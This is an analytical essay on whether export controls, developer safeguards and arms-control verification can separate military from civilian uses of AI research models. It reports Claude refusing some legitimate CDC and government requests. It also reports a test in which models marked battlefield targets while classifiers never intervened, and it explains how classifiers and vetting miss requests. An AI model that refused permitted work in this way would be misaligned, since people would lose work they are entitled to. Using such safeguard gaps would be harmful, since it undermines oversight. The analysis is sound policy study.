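Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a model above the thresholds on a foreign hospital's computers. If it published the same model for the whole world, including every foreign army, it would get an automatic licence, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as the company applies. This is reasonable for a government that wants Chinese models to spread, but it is a poor way to separate military from civilian users, because it controls the hospital installation more strictly than a release that armies can use.

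The ministry could make even an automatic licence harder to get. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says the key question is whether the system will amount to extra paperwork or give officials a new way to control open-source AI. The draft may also speed up publication for now. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final, since anything already public would be exempt.

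Open-weight models also limit what American controls on closed models can achieve. The National Law Review cites evaluations by the US government's AI testers, who in May 2026 judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models. In July they found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A foreign laboratory that cannot get the best American model can therefore download one that is perhaps half a year behind and run it on its own computers, where no outside provider can read its requests.

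How much the months-long gap between open-weight and closed models matters depends on the work. Attackers and defenders are racing to find the same software flaws, so a better model can be valuable even if one side has it for only a few weeks. A ten-year missile programme slowed by testing and manufacturing would probably do almost as well with a model several months old. This is a serious weakness in controls that aim at weapons research, though it would matter less if the gap grew.

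Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it well. At one byte per parameter, a model of two trillion parameters needs two terabytes of memory, so just getting answers from it takes a group of advanced chips, which are themselves under American export controls. A state that has enough chips, or settles for a smaller model, can avoid this limit.

### What a threshold costs civilian users

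The simplicity of a capability threshold burdens civilian users, and how much depends heavily on what counts as an export. A foreign university could have kept using a closed American model online under the January 2025 rule, but not under the June letter. The letter was therefore far more burdensome for civilians, but it was also the only one of the two measures that could stop a foreign weapons laboratory from getting answers out of an American model.

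Companies that build products on a model suffer even if they lose it only briefly. For three weeks in June, their software might have had no model to run on, and no published rule could have warned them. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France said that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their models. The National Law Review now advises companies to treat the legal restrictions on a model as seriously as its abilities. Switching to a Chinese model would not free a company from such restrictions. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects China's draft export controls to make Indian businesses uncertain about future releases.

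A fixed size limit may also have to keep rising, as the supercomputer limits did. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion parameters, well above the draft's two trillion.

A threshold also misses small models with dangerous specialities. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 possible weapons ran on a small company's everyday computers, and its size would not have attracted attention. The older tests might work better there, because an exporter who modified such software to search for nerve agents would struggle to deny its purpose. A government that adopted a threshold would therefore still need the older tests, and companies would have to comply with both.

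Narrower restrictions would burden civilians less, but someone has to be able to apply them. A government could require licences only for users in certain countries, or only for armed forces and their suppliers. The developer would then have to know where its users are and whom they work for. Anthropic said that in June it could not even identify at short notice which of its users were foreigners.

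## Can AI developers separate them by choosing users and blocking requests?

Unlike an export official, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can check every request before the model answers and decide whose requests to accept. In doing so, the company applies its own versions of the end-use and end-user tests that governments apply to exports.

### Rules, refusals and classifiers

Developers usually judge requests in several ways at once. They write a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and train the model to decline certain requests. They can also run a classifier, a second AI program that labels conversations harmless or suspicious. Some classifiers stop the model's answer, while others only mark the conversation for a later check.

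Anthropic uses all of these methods on the commercial version of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Department of War. It has much less control over Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. The judge calls the usage policy for the department "a purely contractual limit", because once Anthropic has trained and delivered the model, it cannot technically enforce the policy or directly see what the department does.

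Rules can also fail with ordinary customers if nothing enforces them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Vals AI, an American firm that evaluates models, showed models computer-generated drone images of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 percent of its responses to plain requests, and no company's classifier intervened at any point in the test.

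The test also suggests that trained refusals can disappear between versions. When given satellite images, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November 2025) marked targets in 6 percent of its responses, and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) did so in 92 percent. Anthropic said the results were "not acceptable" and that it was building more safeguards. Anthropic can probably fix much of this, since a request to mark targets in a picture of a battlefield is easy to recognise as military, but it is harder to tell whether a request for help with a heat-shield simulation has a military purpose.

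### A classifier for nuclear weapons

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a secrecy level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they used it to build the classifier.

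Testing the classifier was awkward because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the agency supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results to check. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

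The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. About 73 percent of the test prompts were therefore harmful, so if there were about 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in every 100 harmless prompts would still have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of 80.

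Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. The company reported that it worked well and caught some deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But the company gave no error rates for live use and acknowledged that real conversations were more complex than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Another program, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly labelled these as harmless.

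The classifier reads a conversation, so it can recognise the subject but not who is asking. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) slightly overstates this ability when it describes the classifier as telling a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who is after weapons secrets. The classifier would not distinguish a spy who asked about reactors from any other student of reactors, and it might well mistake a scientist from an American weapons laboratory for a spy.

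Sorting requests by subject works better for nuclear weapons than it would for most research, because few civilians need to design a warhead and a government agency already knows which questions are sensitive. A list of sensitive questions about heat shields would not work, because most of them would be questions that spacecraft engineers ask every day.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose 10 of a developer's million conversations are harmful. If a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones, it finds 9 or 10 of them. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations it flags are harmful.

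In general, the share of alarms that are true is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

where *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the first two numbers from the example and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
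|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |

Nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations are harmful, so these numbers are only illustrative. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because, in this example, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 percent of the time. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent would find, on average, 0.5 more harmful conversations, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would spare 900 people from being wrongly flagged.

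A second check helps a great deal. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the true ones, about 10 false alarms and 9 true ones remain, which a small team could read in a day. Anthropic's summarising program does this kind of checking. But the second check has to use information that the classifier did not, such as the rest of the user's conversations, because a check that analyses the same words in the same way will repeat many of the classifier's mistakes.

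The false alarms would also fall mostly on people whose work involves nuclear topics. A reactor engineer, for example, might regularly set off a nuclear classifier. Suppose all 1,000 false alarms come from 10,000 conversations in which nuclear engineers and medical physicists discuss their work. One in ten of those conversations would then set off an alarm, and a physicist who had 20 such conversations a month could expect two false alarms.

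If the developer blocks the answer, the physicist loses part of a day's work and may stop using the model for that subject. If the developer only sends the conversation for review, the work continues, but a stranger may read unpublished research. A developer could tolerate far more false alarms in a system that only selects conversations for review than in one that blocks them.

Legitimate scientists have already run into refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. According to the court's order, Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Because Anthropic knew who was asking, it could tell that the requests were legitimate, which it could not have done from the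 prompts alone.

### One model under two names

A developer that knows who its users are can keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people it trusts. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was meant for approved organisations.

The main reason for this arrangement is computer security, where defenders and attackers make the same requests. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw in a hospital's software must first find it. A classifier can detect that a user is looking for flaws, but often not why. Anthropic therefore began by choosing who could use the model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which used an earlier Mythos model for cyber defence. According to the court's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before letting anyone outside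 the company use the model, and later gave government partners access too.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to loosen the safeguards for more organisations through a programme called Daybreak.

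Vetting would also reduce false alarms. If nuclear engineers and medical physicists cause 900 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example, a developer that checks who they are and exempts them is left with 100. But the developer would then miss any harmful conversations the exempt users have. Small laboratories and independent researchers may also struggle to prove they are trustworthy, even when their work is as harmless as a large institute's. Researchers in countries that the developer or its government distrusts may fail the vetting no matter what documents they provide.

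Vetting users has the usual weakness of an end-user test, because many of the organisations that pass do both military and civilian work. A developer can confirm that an aerospace company is real and protects its accounts reasonably well, but would still have to judge the company's requests to find out whether it is using the model for a satellite or a missile.

A developer also does not have sole control over who uses its models. The June export letters showed that the American government can cut off everyone's access to a model and then decide who gets it back.

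### "All lawful uses"

A developer's limits may also conflict with what its own government wants, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War went to court over such a conflict. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

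In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

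The department's central argument was about who decides how the military fights. Hegseth wrote that it must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, added practical complaints in a memo and later declarations. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. He also said that someone at Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the company could change the model's behaviour.

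The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the department in court. It argued that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to the public for wars.

Anthropic replied that its limits were partly about what Claude could do reliably. Amodei told Michael in an email that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's expertise. Anthropic did not think Claude could handle lethal autonomous warfare safely. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly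 offered to help it move to another supplier.

Both sides had a reasonable point. A commander can't plan an operation around software that might refuse to help halfway through. But a company knows things about its product that the customer doesn't, and people wouldn't usually accuse a parachute supplier of seeking a veto for saying its parachutes were unsafe above a certain weight. The surveillance limit is harder to defend on these grounds, because Anthropic objected to the use itself as well as to Claude's mistakes.

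On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

### Two courts, two laws

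Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model after delivering it. The department had moved away from claiming that Anthropic could do so, and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

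Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. Part of her evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei a day after the department finalised the designation, in which he said the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also noted that officials kept discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and that the National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to news reports. But her ruling does not oblige the department to buy Claude, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that it can still reject Anthropic's terms and use another supplier.

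The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law. That law is broader, according to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which treats neither company policy nor malice as the key to the case. The law applies to "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whether or not they are an adversary.

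 In its account, the department won because under this law it did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-to-one majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought only its actions mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she thought the majority had interpreted the word "manipulate" too broadly.

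The two rulings partly reflect different safeguards. Lin emphasised that the usage policy was only a contract and that Anthropic could not interfere with a delivered model. The majority in Washington emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which stay in the model wherever it is used. PJ Media reports that the record in that case describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. A trained refusal affects a military user more directly than a line in a contract.

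On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the defence department can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, while other agencies can still use the model.

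The department also had other suppliers, including OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound much like the ones Anthropic lost its contracts over. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, and outsiders cannot easily check how the limits work in practice.

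Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped an engineer from using Claude to design a warhead's heat shield. The government interrupted weapons research when, after Trump's order, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The NNSA had built the nuclear classifier with Anthropic only the year before.

### States that run their own models

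All of these tools work only if the user needs the developer for access to a model. A state that trains its own model decides what the model refuses, if anything, who uses it, and whether anyone keeps a record. An American company's classifier cannot screen requests from a Chinese weapons laboratory that runs a Chinese model on its own computers. Nor can a developer screen requests to an open-weight model that a state has downloaded and runs itself.

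States that buy a model and run it on their own networks are in a similar position. Claude Gov shows how little a developer can see or stop after delivery, even when the customer is its own government and has signed a usage policy. The developer can refuse to supply the next version, which would hurt a customer who wants the newest model but matter less to a laboratory that is content with the one it has.

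Blocking and vetting are more useful against people who have no model of their own and little expertise, such as a small group trying to make a weapon. Even against them, the benefit is uncertain, because beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues gained only modestly from models without safety filters. A state with few chips and few specialists might lose more if the developers of the best closed models refused to serve it. But its engineers could still ask for help with ordinary programming and physics wherever a developer accepted them as customers, and most of their requests would contain nothing for a classifier to flag.

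## When can states verify limits on a technology that also has civilian uses?

Foreign export officials and developers cannot control how a state uses models it trains and runs itself. Other governments can still try to reach an agreement with it, for example to keep AI out of the design of new warheads. Each side would then want to verify that the other keeps to the agreement. States have verified limits on some technologies with civilian uses, such as nuclear reactors, and have failed with others, such as satellites. Political scientists have an explanation for the difference, and a fairly clear prediction about AI research assistance follows from it.

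### What inspectors see by accident

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states enter expensive arms races when they could in principle get the same result more cheaply by negotiating. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

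Verification is difficult because inspectors also see things they did not come to check. An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles may learn how best to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to be close enough to deter cheating, but not so close that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman work out the minimum with a model in which one state is tempted to build a new weapon in secret. Leaving out an adjustment for the fact that later gains count for less, the state will keep the agreement if

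(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that the other side detects it in that period if it hasn't succeeded, and *S* is the benefit the agreement can offer for compliance. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

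Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If *p* is 0.1, the other side must detect cheating at least a third of the time. If *p* doubles to 0.2 and nothing else changes, it must do so about 88 percent of the time.

This makes AI relevant even to agreements that never mention it. A model that helps a secret weapons programme succeed sooner raises *p*, so the other side would have to monitor the weapons themselves more closely. The effect is probably smaller than in this example as long as testing and production still set the pace of most programmes.

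The most access a state will allow inspectors depends on the secrets that monitoring would expose. If detecting cheating requires more access than that, no amount of access will work and the two sides keep arming. But if spies and satellites can already detect enough cheating, the states don't need inspectors and their secrets stay safe. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses.

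Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The inspectors could therefore never reassure the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

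Negotiators can sometimes make verification easier by choosing which activity to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for a bomb with a ban on assembling the bomb. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while assembly is quick, could happen at many military bases and looks like testing ordinary explosives. To verify a ban on assembly, inspectors would therefore need access to far more places that hold other secrets.

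### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends this argument to explain how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. It describes each technology by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it has four attributes. The first is physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some microbes are microscopic and identical in peaceful and military use. The second is the development pathway, meaning whether makers use the same equipment and methods for both versions. The third is deployment patterns, meaning where and how people use the technology. The fourth is conversion speed, meaning how quickly someone could turn the civilian version into a military one, since a slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

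If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states need better intelligence or closer inspections to detect cheating. Whether they can tolerate those inspections depends on a second property, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration has two attributes, the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, which is roughly what it costs to make or use one more unit. Cheap technologies spread, especially if they began as commercial products.

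Integration matters because inspectors learn more by accident when a technology is widely used. They may find weaknesses in other weapons that use it, or see unrelated equipment nearby. Even in a civilian factory, they could estimate how many weapons the country could make in a war, and they could steal trade secrets. Inspecting a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals very little about tanks or aircraft.

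The two properties produce four zones, two of which Vaynman and Volpe name after the main obstacle to an agreement.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | Detection constraint: states need close inspections but can usually tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint: inspections are risky, but states can avoid or restrict them (warships, aircraft) | Dead zone: states need close inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

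### Twenty-nine episodes

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Five of these moved from one category to another as they developed, which gives 29 episodes. The table shows the number of episodes in which states agreed to limit the technology to some degree.

| Zone | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
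|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 16, though in three the victors of a war imposed it |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 1, with no verification protocol |

States reached an agreement in 21 of the 24 episodes outside the dead zone but in only one of the five inside it, the Biological Weapons Convention. The other four concerned cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and motor vehicles.

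The pattern is striking, but five episodes are not many, and one of them, motor vehicles, adds almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to reach an agreement on motor vehicles, so the lack of one is hard to blame on verification. Counting any agreement as a success is also generous, because the list includes machine guns, which hardly any army has had to do without. Vaynman and Volpe also scored the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them themselves. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, five were neutral and none contradicted it.

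They also deliberately leave politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to limit their arms.

### Satellites, reactors and rockets

Counting agreements can't show that verification problems prevented the others, so the case studies are more informative. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. Because they were confident in these judgments, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provisions for verification.

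In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union began to operate space stations, and the United States developed the Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. Satellites also came into use for shipping and surveying, and for military targeting and navigation. Military uses of space technology had become harder to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology had become more integrated into both civilian and military activities.

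The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was a civilian vehicle but could not work out how to let the Soviets check. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It added that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

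Bad relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which some historians blame for the failure to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, probably made an agreement harder. But they did not stop the two governments from agreeing on weapons they could identify. In June 1979 they signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers. The first talks on anti-satellite weapons had also stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December.

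Civilian and military nuclear technology were just as hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and according to an American intelligence estimate from 1963, the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme looked almost the same as those of a peaceful one. Yet under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, many states accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

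States could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are largely separate from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they did not mention any risk to their armed forces. They also thought inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

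The rocket case is the most encouraging, because military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Its satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both space and missile sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

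By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. Armies had begun to put missiles in underground silos, while space agencies built bigger rockets, kept using liquid fuel and launched from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in the SALT negotiations. They had developed the rockets differently because they wanted missiles that would survive an attack and space rockets that could lift heavier loads, not for the sake of arms control.

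Coe and Vaynman use the same two negotiations to show the effect of better intelligence, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets had its own effect. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellite photographs don't help much if military and civilian launch pads look identical.

### Scoring research assistance

Vaynman and Volpe did not score AI models that assist research, but their method is easy to apply.

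| Attribute | AI models that assist research | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | The same weights can run on the same chips for both uses | Hard to distinguish |
| Development pathway | Developers train one general model for everyone, though a weapons laboratory may train it further on secret data | Mostly hard to distinguish |
| Deployment pattern | Scientists give it similar tasks in both fields, but weapons laboratories use closed networks | Mostly hard to distinguish |
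| Conversion speed | The user only has to make a different request | Hard to distinguish |
| Range of uses | Nearly all of science and engineering, and much else | Highly integrated |
| Marginal cost | Training is expensive, but each further use is cheap | Highly integrated |

This puts research assistance in the dead zone. Hickey applied the two properties to foundation models in general and also found that these models are highly integrated and that their military and civilian uses are mostly hard to distinguish.

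The two middling scores do not change the result. A classified network such as Venado's is an observable sign that a laboratory is doing secret work, but a foreign government already knows that about Los Alamos and wants to know what the work is. It could learn more from the secret training data, but the laboratory would hide it.

Suppose the United States and Russia agreed that their weapons laboratories could use AI to maintain existing warheads but not to design new ones. To check compliance, a Russian inspector would need to read what scientists at Los Alamos had asked their models. Those requests would probably describe how American warheads age and where they might fail, which is some of the most sensitive information the United States has. Russia would object to American inspectors for the same reason.

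Limits on research assistance may be even harder to verify than Coe and Vaynman's model implies. They assume that a state could give inspectors enough access to make detection of cheating certain. But an observer who read every message in the heat-shield project would often not learn its purpose. Inspectors who could also question the engineers and follow the finished heat shield to the test range would eventually find out, but by then they would be inspecting the whole missile programme.

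Military integration, which Vaynman and Volpe assess separately from civilian integration, is the least certain part of the scoring. A low score would have been reasonable when Hickey wrote in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that the American weapons laboratories use a commercial model.

### Research tools and the missing evidence

The data set is a weaker guide to research tools than the scoring suggests, because it covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains in its online appendix that the data set leaves out components, technologies that improve other weapons, support equipment and means of production. An AI model that helps design missiles fits best in one of these excluded categories, either as a technology that improves weapons or as a means of producing them.

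The appendix includes quick scores for a dozen excluded technologies. Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and say that states have never seriously considered agreements to limit such technologies. Adding them would therefore have made the theory look stronger.

They left out technologies such as electricity partly because they think states have little to gain from mutual restraint in them, and that competition can leave both sides better off. Nobody proposed a treaty to limit electricity, so the lack of one is not evidence that verification was too hard.

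This is a fair decision, but it leaves two explanations for the lack of agreements on research assistance. States may want one but be unable to verify it, or they may not want one because a general limit would also slow down their medicine and industry. The second explanation seems at least as plausible at present, given how little anyone knows about how much AI speeds up a whole weapons programme. If it is right, better verification would not by itself produce an agreement. That could change if AI began to shorten weapons programmes by years.

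States have considered some limits on supercomputers. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls, and Vaynman and Volpe count similar export regimes for missile and nuclear technology as arms control. But the supercomputer rules restricted sales to other countries, not the members' own weapons research, so they required no inspections of weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos.

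The appendix describes one serious attempt to inspect means of production, made after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles limited what German factories could make for the army. Germany had about 7,000 factories, and many of them could make both military and commercial goods. The victors told their inspectors to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery "especially intended" for war material, which is close to the "specially designed" test in today's export law.

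The inspectors struggled to do this because many machines had both military and civilian uses. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. Germany kept much of its machinery, so inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits to check that factories had not gone back to making weapons. Germany tolerated these visits because it had lost the war. No state with a large nuclear arsenal is likely to accept similar inspections of its research laboratories.

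The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better reason to doubt that the dead zone rules out agreement. It has intrusive inspections, even though chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian chemicals and the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical weapons had only a narrow role in armed forces, so inspectors could learn little about other weapons. Chemical companies had more to lose, and they pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

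Biotechnology since 1953 has the same scores as chemistry. Its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, its military integration is low and its civilian integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemistry in the detection zone and biotechnology in the dead zone. Only the chemical treaty has a verification system with inspectors, and the scores alone cannot explain why.

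Wide civilian use of AI is not enough to make inspections unacceptable. Developers could press for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, as chemical companies did. But inspectors would have less to examine than the tanks and pipes of a chemical plant, because the only trace of a model's help with a missile may be a few design decisions.

### A cartel for military AI

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe concluded that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges", because any sign of military use would lie deep in a system's code and states would refuse to reveal that code. They were thinking more of systems that make decisions without human involvement than of models that help with research. They suggested rules on how states use AI instead of limits on what AI they have, even though other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

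They returned to the subject two years later in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They still place AI in the dead zone. They also reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", arguing that an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about other weapons, whereas checking a foundation model would probably require access to its algorithms, training data and the ways people use it.

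They changed their proposal and now treat AI mainly as something that alters other weapons. They ask whether it makes those weapons easier or harder to distinguish from civilian technology, and they expect it to make them harder to distinguish unless governments intervene. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so someone could turn an automated cargo ship into a warship by adding missile launchers, and it would still look like any other cargo ship.

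One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems recognisable. Members might put a digital watermark in every military AI system, run it on special hardware or develop it on separate networks. They would share advanced military AI only with countries that did the same. The proposal is partly modelled on the rocket case, because governments chose to separate missiles from space rockets.

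Some argue that companies would take part in verification for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost the industry $600 million a year in lost sales. AI companies similarly want government contracts and would prefer to help write the rules. The argument is plausible for companies that sell to armed forces, although those customers may want secrecy more than recognisable products.

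In their proposal, Vaynman and Volpe also explicitly assume that no state can gain an overwhelming advantage by developing the most advanced AI first, and that any secret lead would be short. They further assume that blurring the line between military and civilian systems would not bring large or lasting benefits, and that the rules would not force companies to reveal valuable secrets. If these assumptions are wrong, the temptation to cheat may be too strong for any agreement to work.

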